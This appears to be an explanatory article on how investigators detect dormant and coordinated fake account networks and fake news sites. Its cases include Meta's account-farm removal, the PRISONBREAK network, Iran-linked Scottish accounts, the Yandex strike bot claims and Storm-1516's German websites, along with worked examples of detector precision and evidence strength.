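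Meta also blocked more than 10,000 web domains that scammers had used, or could have used, to imitate the parcel-delivery pages of convenience stores in Taiwan. It found new ones by comparing recently registered domains with patterns associated with the stores' brands, before anyone had used them against people on its platforms. Scammers can't remove this registration signal without ruining the deception, because the domain has to resemble the brand to fool people. Dormant accounts are harder to detect this way because almost any plausible name will do.

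### An active network of similar size

In the same report, Meta describes a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that it could study through their activity. The network filled large Facebook Groups with AI-generated images, celebrity pictures and emotional posts about religion or politics, mostly to attract people in the United States. The scammers told those who responded that they had won a prize, then moved the conversation off Facebook, asked for personal details and demanded a fee in gift cards to release the prize.

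The posts contained coded strings, which Meta believes the operators used to track their campaigns, much as marketers track advertisements. The accounts also shared infrastructure, and a few devices ran a disproportionate number of them. The accounts' stated locations spanned many countries, but Meta linked the core of the network to people in Nigeria.

Coded strings appear only in posts, so they cannot help find dormant accounts. Shared devices might, because a device leaves a trace when someone uses it to open an account as well as when they use it to post. Meta does not say whether the Pakistani accounts shared devices.

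Investigators have more evidence once a network is active, but by the time they find it, people may already be losing money. User reports are also an unreliable warning. Meta notes that many people took the bait posts for ordinary junk and may never have reported them.

Information from outside the platform can help detect accounts that have shown little activity. The National Elder Fraud Coordination Center, a US anti-fraud group, gave Meta email addresses linked to fraud, which led to more than 2,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts. The accounts were mostly run from Ghana and Nigeria, and their operators were still largely preparing their scams. These addresses were useful because someone else had already connected them to fraud, but patterns in email addresses can also be evidence, as in the disputed Romanian case.

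### How many innocent accounts would a detector flag?

Meta published no error rates for the removal of the 575,000 accounts, and it did not say how many owners had appealed or how many of those appeals had succeeded. Appeals would be a poor measure of error anyway, because people who have abandoned an account may not notice that it has been removed.

A made-up example shows why the error rate matters so much. Suppose Facebook has 3 billion accounts, 575,000 of which belong to an account farm, and a detector that examines account names has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag about 569,000 farm accounts and about 3 million innocent ones. Its precision would be about 16%, so roughly five out of six flagged accounts would be innocent.

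We could add a weaker detector that looks for suspicious bursts of sign-ups, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, the results are as follows.

| Flag an account if | Farm accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name is suspicious | 569,000 | 3.0 million | 16% |
| The sign-up time is suspicious | 518,000 | 30.0 million | 1.7% |
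| Both are suspicious | 512,000 | 30,000 | 94% |
| Either is suspicious | 574,000 | 33.0 million | 1.7% |

The sign-up detector is nearly useless alone, but requiring both signals removes 99% of the name detector's false alarms. It also means the platform misses about 63,000 farm accounts, compared with about 6,000 if it uses names alone.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer using odds. Before any evidence, the odds that an account belongs to the farm are about 1 to 5,216. A positive result multiplies those odds by the detector's recall divided by its false-positive rate, a ratio of 990 for names and 90 for sign-up times. After positive results from both detectors, the odds are 990 × 90 / 5,216, or about 17 to 1.

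The multiplication works only if the two detectors' mistakes are independent. If a class of schoolchildren all joined on the same afternoon under joke names, both detectors would flag them, and the second result would add little. Suppose such cases were common enough that 20% of the innocent accounts with suspicious names also had suspicious sign-up times, instead of 1%. The combined rule would flag about 600,000 innocent accounts, and its precision would fall to 46%. A weak second detector with unrelated errors can therefore be more useful than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes as the first.

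Restricting the search to a smaller group also improves precision. If all 575,000 farm accounts were among 10 million opened during a few unusual bursts, the name detector would flag only about 9,400 innocent accounts in that group, and its precision would be 98%.

These examples count every account outside the farm as innocent, but Meta estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in late 2025. Some of the false alarms would therefore be fake accounts from other operations, though most would probably still belong to real people.

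Meta may have done much better than 16%, especially if it examined the accounts in batches. Outsiders cannot check, because Meta did not name the accounts or explain most of the signals. Meta shared technical indicators for the influence operations in the same report but does not mention releasing any for this network.

### How early did Meta find them?

Meta said it found the accounts through an unusual linguistic signal before they could engage with anyone, but it did not say how long they had existed.

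Meta acted quickly if the accounts were a few weeks old, but if they were several years old, they had passed its earlier checks and been available to buyers all that time. Meta calls the signal novel, so it may not have been checking for it when the accounts were created. A platform that keeps its registration records can test old accounts for a newly discovered signal, even long after the signal first appeared.

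It is also unclear what share of the operator's accounts Meta found. The operator may have made others with better names, or sold some before the removal. Meta describes the accounts it disabled as mostly dormant, but does not say how many had been active or what the active ones had done.

### The market for pre-aged accounts

Meta thinks the accounts' creators were probably suppliers who would leave the scams to others, although it cannot rule out that one group did both. It divides fraud into five stages: building infrastructure, preparing digital assets, engaging victims, taking their money or data, and cleaning up. Creating and aging accounts belongs to the second stage, and a supplier can sell them at that point without dealing with victims.

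Storing an account costs very little, and buyers may pay more for an older one. But a mistake in the program that creates the accounts affects the whole stock, and once a platform learns to recognize that mistake, the supplier can lose years of inventory in a day. Suppliers therefore have a reason to sell early or to use several methods of creating accounts.

Influence operators buy from account farms too. Meta found a network in France and Spain run by freelancers who were probably working for Russians. The operators used fake profiles, some of which appeared to come from account farms, to manage Pages and buy advertisements. Meta removed only eight Facebook accounts, 24 Pages and six Instagram accounts, but about 184,200 accounts followed at least one of the Pages. An influence operation can therefore operate with a tiny fraction of the accounts a large farm produces. Removing a scammer's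 stock of accounts may also take accounts away from political customers.

Other operators build their own reserves of accounts. Meta reports that an Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan created spare accounts to help its media brands survive removals. Alethea found that Doppelgänger had opened its month-old X accounts within a two-day period, but a batch of about 50 would be hard to notice among a platform's ordinary sign-ups without other evidence connecting the accounts.

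Selling an account creates another opportunity to detect it, because the buyer may log in from a different country, use a new device or change the account's name. Meta regards each handoff between specialists as a weak point it can target, although an operator who makes and uses the same accounts may avoid this risk.

Reactivation can leave similar traces even if ownership doesn't change. Before Hungary's 2026 election, a Russian network returned to dormant Pages, some of which it had created months earlier and filled with legitimate news. It renamed them simultaneously just before starting its campaigns. Unrelated owners would be unlikely to rename their Pages at the same time, so the renaming could have served as a late warning. Meta removed the network before the election but does not say whether the renaming helped to find it.

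## Iran-related accounts that switched on and off together

Meta found its stored accounts by searching records that nobody else has. Outside researchers usually discover a dormant network after it has started posting, and must then reconstruct its past from public traces. A well-documented example is PRISONBREAK, a network of more than 50 X accounts that posed as ordinary Iranians and urged people in Iran to overthrow the government. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and at Clemson University describe the network in *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025).

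Nearly all the accounts opened in 2023, and they posted almost nothing until January 2025. The researchers noticed them because, in June 2025, one of the accounts posted a fake video of an air strike that several news organizations thought was real.

### Five features in common

Darren Linvill and colleagues at Clemson first identified 37 accounts, which shared five features:

1. They posted during the same hours of the day.
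2. They used X's website, although most people use the phone app.
3. They had stolen profile pictures that did not identify the person shown, and their biographies gave no identifying details.
4. They posted the same material, including identical strings of hashtags.
5. They all dated from 2023, and almost all of them stayed silent until January 2025.

Citizen Lab eventually listed 53 accounts, 23 of them opened in August 2023 and nine each in April and September of that year. One opened in February 2025, although the report says elsewhere that all of them date from 2023. The network's posting increased at about 9:30 a.m. Tehran time, declined after 6:30 p.m. and nearly stopped overnight. At least 75% of the posts came from X's desktop site, and 30 of the 53 profile pictures partly or completely hid the person's face.

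Several of these features could have innocent explanations. Iranians who publicly criticize their government have good reason to hide their faces. A genuine campaign group might post during office hours, from desktop computers, with an agreed list of hashtags. The five features also overlap as evidence, because one team working at desks would produce the first two together. Stealing photographs is harder to explain innocently, and so is opening dozens of accounts and leaving them almost unused for 13 to 23 months.

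Citizen Lab does not say which features Linvill's team used to find the accounts. If the team searched for accounts opened in 2023, the accounts' shared creation year would not be evidence of a single operator.

The email addresses are better evidence because they were not part of the original list of similarities. About half of the accounts had registered with addresses at the same domain. The researchers could see only a partly masked version of it, beginning with "b", but it did not match Gmail, Outlook or any popular service they knew of that starts with "b". If the domain is as obscure as it seems, this is a strong case of infrastructure overlap. X can see the full addresses, so it could have noticed this registration signal in 2023.

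Fittarelli and colleagues have high confidence that the network is coordinated and inauthentic. The combined evidence justifies that confidence, even though most of the individual features would not on their own.

### The Evin Prison video

Israel began a 12-day air campaign against Iran on June 13, 2025. On June 23 it struck Evin Prison in Tehran, notorious for its treatment of political prisoners. Iranian authorities put the death toll at 80. Human Rights Watch established the times of the strikes from satellite images, heat data, witnesses and early online reports. Fittarelli and colleagues compared those times with the times of the network's posts.

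| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account posts about an explosion at Evin |
| 12:05 | Another account posts a fabricated video of a strike on the prison entrance |
| 12:06 | Someone outside the network posts the earliest apparently genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers found |
| 12:09 | A third account in the network claims to have heard the explosions |
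| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network starts urging people to go to the prison and free the inmates |

The first post needs no special explanation. It came 35 minutes after the strikes began, by which time anyone nearby could have heard them.

The video is more suspicious. The operators published it within 48 minutes of the first strike, and a minute before the earliest genuine footage. It showed an explosion at the main entrance, and a photograph in CyberScoop's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran* confirms that the strikes destroyed it. Either the operators knew about the attack beforehand, or they learned or guessed what Israel had hit and worked very quickly.

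The operators could have made the Evin video quickly. By mid-2025, software could turn a photograph into a short clip within minutes, and a prison's gate is an obvious part to show. The operators were also well practiced. They had shared at least nine posts with scenes of supposed unrest on the first day of the war, and from June 20 to 22 they had promoted videos of people supposedly shouting "Death to Khamenei" from their homes. Fittarelli and colleagues accept that a professional team might have made the video without notice, but they think advance knowledge is more likely.

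They also point to a second video, which appeared within an hour of the end of the bombing. The professionally edited video combined AI-generated images with apparently real footage of officials abusing detainees. It received 46,000 views, while the network's other appeals to free the prisoners received very few. Advance preparation would explain the video's quick release well, but an editor could have collected the older footage at any time during the war.

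The timing is therefore very good evidence that several accounts were working together on one story. It is weaker evidence that the operators knew about the strike in advance, and it does not directly show who they were.

### The attribution to Israel

Fittarelli and colleagues used analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst lists the possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it. This makes it harder to favor one theory and count only the evidence that fits it.

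They rated the likelihood that the Israeli government ran the network, directly or through a contractor, as high, US government involvement as medium-high, and involvement by any other government as low. These ratings can't be probabilities in the usual sense, because the three explanations exclude one another and at most one can be more likely than not. It is safer to read the ratings as a ranking.

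The case against other governments rests mainly on the timing, since few of them would have known that Israel was about to bomb the prison. The United States might have known, so the researchers needed other evidence to rank it below Israel. They gave several reasons:

- Israel's attack on Hamas officials in Qatar in September 2025 seems to have taken US officials by surprise, so Israel may not have told them about Evin either.
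- Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted the fabricated video.
- The network promoted an openly pro-Israeli account.
- The network's hours matched a working day in the Middle East.

Some of these reasons are weak. News organizations also shared the video without having made it, so Sa'ar may have been fooled as well. The posting hours fit a working day in Israel slightly better than one in Iran, but the two countries' clocks differed by only half an hour that summer. Any operator trying to reach Iranians, wherever it was based, would also want to post while they were awake.

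The pro-Israeli account TelAviv_Tehran openly used an AI-generated presenter. At 12:09, four minutes after PRISONBREAK's video, it posted its own artificial video of Evin burning, and it shared several other videos with the network. Citizen Lab examined 83 of the 163 accounts that had reposted one of TelAviv_Tehran's messages. Seventy looked like accounts that sell engagement, and all 70 had shared at least one PRISONBREAK post. This overlap could mean that TelAviv_Tehran and PRISONBREAK had the same operator, or that two customers had used the same seller. Fittarelli and colleagues have medium confidence that the two coordinated at least partly.

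The researchers say they cannot conclusively attribute the network because they lack the identifying records that X holds. They sent X the list of accounts on September 30, 2025, and had received no reply when they published in October. CyberScoop's opening sentence nevertheless calls the network "Israeli-backed". The Israeli embassy in Washington did not immediately answer CyberScoop's request for comment.

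### What the long silence adds

The PRISONBREAK accounts had been posting for about five months before the Evin video drew attention to them. Although the network is sometimes cited as a case of detecting dormant accounts, researchers recognized the dormancy only afterward, from the accounts' histories. Without such a conspicuous fake, outsiders might not have looked at the accounts at all.

The silence was still useful evidence once the researchers had a set of suspect accounts. Only about 0.5% of the network's posts date from before 2025, and all of those were reposts of other people's material. That would be odd for dozens of unconnected activists, especially ones who later posted throughout the working day.

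A shared silence is convincing evidence of coordination only if it is rare among comparable accounts. Citizen Lab gives no real figures for comparison, but suppose 500,000 Persian-language accounts opened in 2023 and 1% of them happened to stay quiet until early 2025. Someone could easily pick 37 unrelated accounts from those 5,000. The silence therefore has to be considered alongside the shared content and email domain, which 37 accounts picked arbitrarily from the 5,000 would be unlikely to have in common.

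The date of reactivation is even harder to interpret. Fittarelli and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been responding to a specific directive, and note that tensions between Israel and Iran were rising in January 2025. But the war began five months later, and in most months an analyst could find some event in the Middle East to explain a change. The operators might also have hired new staff or signed a new contract. Reactivation is better evidence when it is sudden and the investigator can say in advance which event should cause it. PRISONBREAK's posting grew in January and over the following months, so there is no precise start to compare with events. The date itself may also be disputed, as it was for the activation of a TikTok network in Romania.

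The creation dates also don't show who opened the accounts. The final operators may have created them in 2023 and let them age, or bought them from someone else. X might be able to tell from a change in devices or login locations, but the public posts fit either explanation.

### Scottish accounts and Iran's shutdowns

Accounts that stop posting at the same time can also reveal a network. On June 13, 2025, the first day of the war, an X account under the name Fiona, supposedly run by a supporter of Scottish independence, stopped posting for sixteen days. The UK Defence Journal, a British news site that had been watching the account, saw dozens of others with similar themes stop at about the same time. The site places Iran's internet blackout between June 13 and 25.

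It seemed obvious that the accounts were run from Iran, because an internet blackout there would not stop someone in Glasgow from posting on X. Schneier (2025), in *Iranian Blackout Affected Misinformation Campaigns*, called this "one way to identify fake accounts". A reader replied that a single event proved little, particularly on a subject as contentious as Scottish independence.

The reader had a point, because the June evidence left several questions open. The Journal had been following a handful of accounts closely, but it is less clear how many of the others it had identified before they went quiet. Fiona's silence also lasted several days longer than the blackout. And the war could have disrupted an Iranian operation in other ways, such as by forcing its staff to leave their office. That last possibility hardly matters if the question is only whether the operators were in Iran, since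 disruption by either the war or the blackout would suggest they were.

The Israeli company Cyabra produced a much larger estimate. According to the Journal, it found that 26% of the accounts posting about Scottish independence were inauthentic and had written more than 3,000 posts in six weeks. The Jerusalem Post, citing The Telegraph, reports more cautiously that about 26% of the users Cyabra scanned could be fake. Cyabra's figure depends on how well it recognizes fake accounts, and the blackout does not test that for accounts that kept posting.

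In November 2025, Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, reported new data connecting the accounts to Iran. It described the June silence as circumstantial evidence consistent with the new data. The accounts also had similar creation dates, posted in sync and used AI-generated profile pictures.

A second test came on January 8, 2026, when Iran's government shut off the internet again during widespread protests. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) calls the shutdown one of the most extensive ever. The UK Defence Journal reported that the same Scottish-themed accounts stopped almost simultaneously. They had been posting intensively just before the shutdown. According to The Jerusalem Post, one account in the wider group announced a coup in Edinburgh, with army tanks on the Royal Mile.

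The January silence is much better evidence than the June one, because people had already named the accounts and could predict what would happen if Iran disconnected again. The evidence would be stronger still if the Journal or Cyabra had published the full June list and reported how many of those accounts were still active in early January and how many of them then went quiet.

Some Iranian accounts can also keep posting during a shutdown. In the 2026 shutdown, Iran let some users keep their access to the outside internet, a practice known as whitelisting. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) describes networks of whitelisted accounts that published steadily on X while most people in the country could not. A covert operator with the same access would show no gap in posting, so continued activity does not rule out an Iranian operator, even though silence during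 a shutdown may suggest one.

Even a convincing silence during an internet shutdown shows only that the operator is in Iran. It doesn't show that the operator works for the government, because a shutdown also disconnects private spammers and people posting on their own behalf. It also doesn't discredit people with similar opinions. The New Arab's *UK says pro-indy Scotland X accounts went silent as Iran cut net* (2026) reports that British authorities were examining the alleged network, and notes that the Scottish independence movement is grassroots and has no connection to the Iranian government.

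### Testing a shared silence

An internet outage can serve as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but that affects one group and not another. Researchers need three things to learn anything reliable from it.

Researchers need a list of accounts drawn up before the outage. Suppose 20,000 accounts discuss Scottish independence, and 2% of them happen to be inactive throughout a particular fortnight. A researcher who searches afterward will find 400 accounts that went silent together, even if no operator was involved. But if the researcher had named 40 suspects in advance, only about one would be expected to go silent by coincidence. If the accounts take breaks independently of one another, the chance that ten or more of the 40 would go silent is about one in 200 million.

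The events of January 2026 are useful because a second outage removes most of the coincidences. Of the 400 accounts that were silent the first time, only about eight would also be silent the second time by chance, although people who take unusually frequent breaks would be more likely to disappear twice.

Researchers also need a comparison group, because holidays and slow news weeks affect many real users at once, and a technical fault at X could affect everyone. For the Scottish accounts, a sensible comparison would be established independence supporters whose identities are known. Suppose the suspects' output falls from 1,000 posts a day to 300 during the outage, while the comparison group's falls from 5,000 to 4,000. The comparison group's output fell by 20%, so without the outage the suspects should have written about 800 posts a day. Their actual output was 62.5% below that, which is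 a better measure of the outage's effect than the raw fall of 70%.

Finally, researchers need to know how much the accounts' activity normally varies. A two-day gap means little for someone who posts once a week. Most people also post less on some days of the week than others, so a Sunday should be compared with earlier Sundays. Deciding beforehand how long a gap has to be to count as silence helps researchers avoid choosing whichever length gives the most striking result.

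These checks would stop investigators from mistaking an ordinary pause for a disconnection, as many people seem to have done in October 2026. They would not rule out every alternative explanation.

### Yandex and the Russian bots

Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers in Sasovo on October 8, the Kaluga region on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. X users soon claimed that Russian-run accounts supporting Germany's AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and Britain's Reform UK had gone quiet. On October 12, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that it had become easier to breathe on social media because there were fewer bots (Allnutt, 2026, *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*).

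Much of the confusion came from the word "bot". The most popular evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. It showed that by October 11 automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak. But most of this traffic comes from Yandex's search crawler, a program that visits web pages so that its search engine can index them. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, explains that Cloudflare was counting automated visits by verified operators, while a social bot imitates a person on a platform and is difficult for Cloudflare to detect. The chart showed that Yandex's crawler had largely stopped, which can be explained without a network of fake accounts.

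Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* tested the claims. Graphika already had maps of thousands of online political communities, so it could compare the accounts' activity before and after the strikes. Six of the most widely shared posts about the supposed silence had received a total of 6.3 million views. One, with 674,000 views, put Reform UK's logo next to the Cloudflare chart and said the party's traffic had collapsed, although the chart contained no data about Reform UK.

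The clearest numbers concern the AfD. On Sunday, October 11, 1,022 accounts in the AfD communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had shared a chart in which activity around the AfD fell by 56%. A drop of that size from the previous Sunday would have left about 18,500 posts. The chart did not name a platform or a source, so Graphika could not check how it was made.

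None of the communities named in the viral posts had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters, and Graphika concluded that there had been no notable decline. It compared similar days using accounts it had already mapped, and a 4% dip meant little given the ordinary variation.

The test could still have missed a small effect. If Russian-run accounts had written 2% of the AfD posts, their complete disappearance would have removed about 840 posts from the weekly comparison, well within the normal range. Graphika's check on the heaviest posters makes it less likely that an important group vanished, but Graphika measured whole communities, and most of their members are presumably real supporters. Its data rules out the collapse that people had described, but a few dozen minor accounts could still have disappeared.

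A list of known Russian accounts would allow a more sensitive test. LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, tracks such networks and found that they kept their usual weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). One network that had promoted fake versions of the German newspaper Die Welt was now promoting a fake version of Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency. Networks that LetsData does not know about might have behaved differently.

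Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, reached a different conclusion after examining suspicious Facebook and Telegram accounts that were discussing 26 topics in Ukraine's part of the internet. Texty's *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу* (2026) reports that their output fell by 83.6% on October 8 and by 42.6% on October 12, and that fewer of the accounts were active. On October 10 and 11, they posted more than on the day before the first strike.

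This does not contradict Graphika, because the Center studied different platforms and a different audience. An 83.6% fall is also too large to dismiss as easily as the AfD figure. But the study covered only October 6 to 12, which leaves two days before the first strike and no earlier Thursday or Monday for comparison. There was no clear drop after the Kaluga strike. The Center suggests that this was because the data center there was only partly damaged, which is plausible, but it proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

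*Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026), a later study by the Ukrainian group CAT-UA, found a weaker pattern. Pro-Kremlin messaging fell on both October 8 and October 11 for three of the five topics the study tracked. If each topic were equally likely to rise or fall each day, at least three of the five would fall on both days about 10% of the time. That calculation ignores the size of the falls and treats the topics as independent, but it explains why the study's "indirect signs" of a partial dip are only suggestive.

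Graphika saw the clearest declines in Russian-speaking communities, which might include some propaganda accounts. But Yandex also provides payments, cloud computing and other services to ordinary Russians, who had plenty of reasons to change their online habits that week.

The Yandex strikes were a poorer natural experiment than Iran's shutdowns. When a country disconnects from the internet, nearly everyone inside it loses access unless the government makes an exception. Damage to Yandex would stop a Russian bot network from posting only if the network depended on Yandex's servers, and no one had established which networks did. The lack of a decline is therefore not evidence that the accounts in these communities were genuine, or that Russia had no accounts among them.

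In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, DiResta (2026) concludes that the evidence does not show Ukrainian strikes silenced Russian bots, and adds that shrinking access to data makes such claims harder to check. In *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes*, Heer (2026) quotes DiResta's complaint that much of the apparent confirmation came from anecdotes about how social media felt. Heer also worries that blaming foreign propaganda for online hostility makes it easier to ignore the platforms and local users responsible for much of it.

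The European Union's Digital Services Act is supposed to give researchers access to platform data, including some internal records. Holnburger says the procedures are often slow, are designed for specific research projects, and frequently end in refusal, so they are little help when a claim spreads within a day. X could investigate much faster by listing the accounts that had regularly connected through Yandex's network before October 8 and counting how many stopped posting when the data centers went down.

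## Storm-1516's news websites prepared before use

Websites leave more public traces, such as server addresses and page code, than social media accounts do, so outsiders can sometimes find a fake site before its operator uses it.

CORRECTIV's *Influence operation exposed* describes more than 100 websites that were posing as German news outlets a month before Germany's federal election of February 2025. Most had not yet carried a planted story. CORRECTIV, an investigative newsroom, found them with help from NewsGuard, a fact-checking company, and the Gnida Project, a group that tracks Russian disinformation.

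All three attributed the sites to Storm-1516, a Russian operation whose stories often start with a staged or AI-generated video in which a supposed whistleblower accuses a politician of a crime or an affair. A fake news site then reports the accusation, and influencers spread it. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer living in Moscow, seems to have created the sites. He told CORRECTIV he had no connection to the Russian government but did not answer detailed questions about the sites.

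Researchers often call Dougan's websites CopyCop. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future uses CopyCop and Storm-1516 as names for the same operation, for example in *Stimmen aus Moskau* (2025). VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, separates the two. In a 2025 report from its parent body, the SGDSN, VIGINUM regards CopyCop as a network of websites that several Russian operations use, including Storm-1516.

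### Counting the German sites

Gnida Project's *Storm-1516 operators are preparing for German election with new fake media network* reports a total of at least 95 sites. NewsGuard's *Russian Propagandist Turns His Sights to German Election* (Pfaller, Schmid and Sadeghi, 2025) reports 102.

| Investigator | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Gnida Project | At least 95, probably 100 | 94 sites that nobody had used or reported, plus one called Presseneu |
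| CORRECTIV | At least 99 new domains, over 100 in all | Registrations from November 19, 2024, plus earlier sites |
| Pfaller and colleagues | 102 | The whole network, from July 2024 |
| Recorded Future | At least 94 | Registrations from November 21, 2024, to January 5, 2025 |
| VIGINUM | More than 100 | Registrations from November 19, 2024, to January 5, 2025 |

The totals differ mainly because the investigators included different sites. CORRECTIV describes three older sites that carried fake stories between July and early November 2024. Adding them to its 99 new domains gives 102, although neither CORRECTIV nor NewsGuard published that sum. Gnida's list omits the three older sites and at least one other, Echozeit, that VIGINUM says the operation used. Recorded Future's 94 matches the number of sites Gnida called unused, but the sets differ because Recorded Future included Presseneu.

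The sites held content before they were used. Recorded Future saw little activity on the 94 sites it identified until January 7, when 443 posts appeared on 74 of them, or about six each. Most were articles from real outlets, rewritten by an AI system. By January 23, when the three groups published their findings, about two weeks of this filler was available for comparison. In the seven weeks before January 7, investigators would have had little to examine except registration and hosting records.

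### From one known site to its siblings

Presseneu was a natural place to start. On December 19, 2024, it claimed that Germany planned to bring in 1.9 million Kenyan workers, and pro-Russian influencers were sharing the article within hours. The investigators did not publish their whole search, and CORRECTIV says only that it relied on "different technical characteristics". Tracing by infrastructure overlap usually works like this:

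1. Start with a site that has carried one of the operation's known fabrications.
2. Record its traces, such as its registration date, hosting company, server address, page template and sources of articles.
3. Search for other sites with the same traces. Specialist databases show which domains have used a given server address and which pages contain a given piece of code.
4. Discard any trace that many unrelated sites share.
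5. Check each remaining candidate against a different kind of trace.
6. Repeat the search from each confirmed sibling.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) starts from 35 American-themed sites, all registered on January 29, 2025. Most used Cloudflare, which hides a site's real server, but Recorded Future concluded that all 35 were almost certainly on one machine. The same machine hosted part of Truefact, a supposed fact-checking organization with nine regional sites. Another Truefact site was on a server in Russia that also held Dougan's personal projects, and two more began as copies of fake sites from France's 2024 election.

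Errors can build up along such a trail. If each link has a 90% chance of being right, a site five links from the starting point has a 59% chance of belonging to the operation (0.9⁵). Investigators can reduce this risk by tying each candidate to several confirmed sites. The same precaution applies when tracing a hidden behavior through copies of a language model.

### How much each link proves

DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) ranks the links between websites. The strongest are shared advertising or analytics codes, author accounts and email addresses, because an operator has to choose to reuse them. Shared server addresses, page templates and images are supporting evidence. DFRLab does not treat a shared hosting company or popular software as evidence on its own.

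By this standard, much of the published evidence for the German network was weak if taken one piece at a time.

Gnida's list has 30 sites hosted by Hostinger, 36 by Namecheap and 30 by SIM-Networks. These companies rent server space to anyone. If Hostinger hosted 100,000 sites for German customers, one of those sites picked at random would have a 0.03% chance of being among the 30 on the list.

A shared server address is better evidence that sites are connected when few other sites use it. VIGINUM found a fake website for President Macron's coalition on the same two addresses as Berliner Wochenzeitung, one of the older fake German sites. It also linked a fake hotel site to two others in the network, partly because they shared a pair of addresses ending in 65 and 66. Recorded Future lists the next two addresses, ending in 67 and 68, among those used by Doppelgänger, a different Russian operation,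 and says they belong to Namecheap. The most likely explanation is that both operations used the same popular company. The hotel site and the two sites linked to it may therefore have shared their addresses with many unrelated customers.

The dates when sites used an address also matter. DFRLab found three Turkish news sites with the same address in their histories, but one had been there on a single day, more than a year before the other two. Without the dates, all three would appear to have shared the address at the same time.

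The operators registered 15 of the German domains on December 14, 2024. Like a burst of new accounts, the shared date is useful mainly once investigators have a list of suspects, because an approaching election also gives real publishers a reason to open news sites. Email addresses are better evidence. Recorded Future found at least 43 throwaway addresses that the operators had used to register groups of fake French sites.

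Some of the German sites used the names of defunct newspapers, such as Berliner Tageblatt and Hamburger Anzeiger. Gnida saw similar naming in the operation's earlier American network. Investigators can use such names to find sites to check, but a genuine publisher might also revive an old title.

According to Gnida, the sites published mostly the same material, but AI had rewritten it separately for each one. Rewriting defeats a search for identical sentences but does not hide which articles the operator selected. Suppose 1,000 suitable articles appear each day, and two unconnected sites each choose ten at random. On average they would have one article in common every ten days, so eight matches in a day would be extremely unlikely. Real editors do not choose at random, and many will cover the day's biggest story. Shared obscure articles are therefore better evidence, as shared obscure links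 are in a coordination network.

Every AI-generated article appeared to have been published at exactly 9:00 UTC. Many publishers schedule their posts, but few would give every article the same time, and dozens of independent sites would be very unlikely to choose the same one.

German law requires such sites to have an Impressum, a page that identifies the publisher. When Gnida checked, only Presseneu had one. Many website owners carelessly omit it, so its absence proves little. But Presseneu was also the only site on the list that Gnida knew the operators had used. They may add an Impressum when they are preparing to publish a fake story, though one example is not enough to know. If they do, its sudden appearance on another site would be a late warning.

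The matching articles and publication times make it very likely that one operator ran the sites. The attribution to Storm-1516 rests on separate evidence, Presseneu's fake story and the similarities with the American sites. Darren Linvill of Clemson University looked at some of the German sites for CORRECTIV and agreed that they were consistent with Storm-1516. Recorded Future and VIGINUM later reached the same conclusion.

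Shared promoters are less reliable evidence of a common operator, because an influencer can promote stories for more than one customer. REST Media, a supposed analysis site that appeared in June 2025, relied for a long time on the influencers who spread Storm-1516's stories. Gnida Project's *Disinformation update* says it was natural to assume that Dougan was involved, but later findings pointed to a different pro-Kremlin group.

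### What exposure changed

On January 30, a week after the exposure, the operators used NRTV, one of the sites on Gnida's list, to publish a video falsely accusing Robert Habeck, Germany's vice chancellor, and another Green politician of helping to steal 50 paintings from a Berlin gallery. VIGINUM also shows a CopyCop site carrying a story against Friedrich Merz, the conservative candidate, whom the operation began to target in February.

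None of the investigators published a final count of how many exposed sites the operators used. Even a low count would not show that exposure had worked, because the operators leave most of their sites unused anyway. By September 2025, nearly eight months after the operators registered the 35 American-themed sites, only six had carried the operators' own fabrications or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were still publishing rewritten news. At that rate, the operators would have used about 16 of the 94 German sites Recorded Future identified, even without exposure.

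The operation continued. Days before the vote, a fake video on X showed someone destroying ballots for the far-right AfD. German security services attributed it to Storm-1516, according to VSquare. The operators could publish videos directly on social media, so losing every fake news site would not have stopped them.

Smirnova, Schwarz and Nazari report in *Storm-1516 and R-FBI* that X users posted links to the operation's Germany-related sites 3,280 times between July 2024 and February 11, 2025. They also found that a single TikTok account gained 3.9 million views with four videos from Storm-1516 and a related Russian organization. Its usual posts drew few viewers, so someone may have artificially boosted the four videos. Recorded Future judged in mid-February that Russian operations had very likely not changed many voters' behavior.

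VIGINUM studied 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025, 45 of which started with disposable social media accounts. Journalists had exposed dozens of these accounts, but the platforms had suspended few of them. The operators used three of the accounts, all on YouTube, in separate operations in September 2023. All three were created on September 30, 2022, and VIGINUM suspects that the operators bought them from one supplier.

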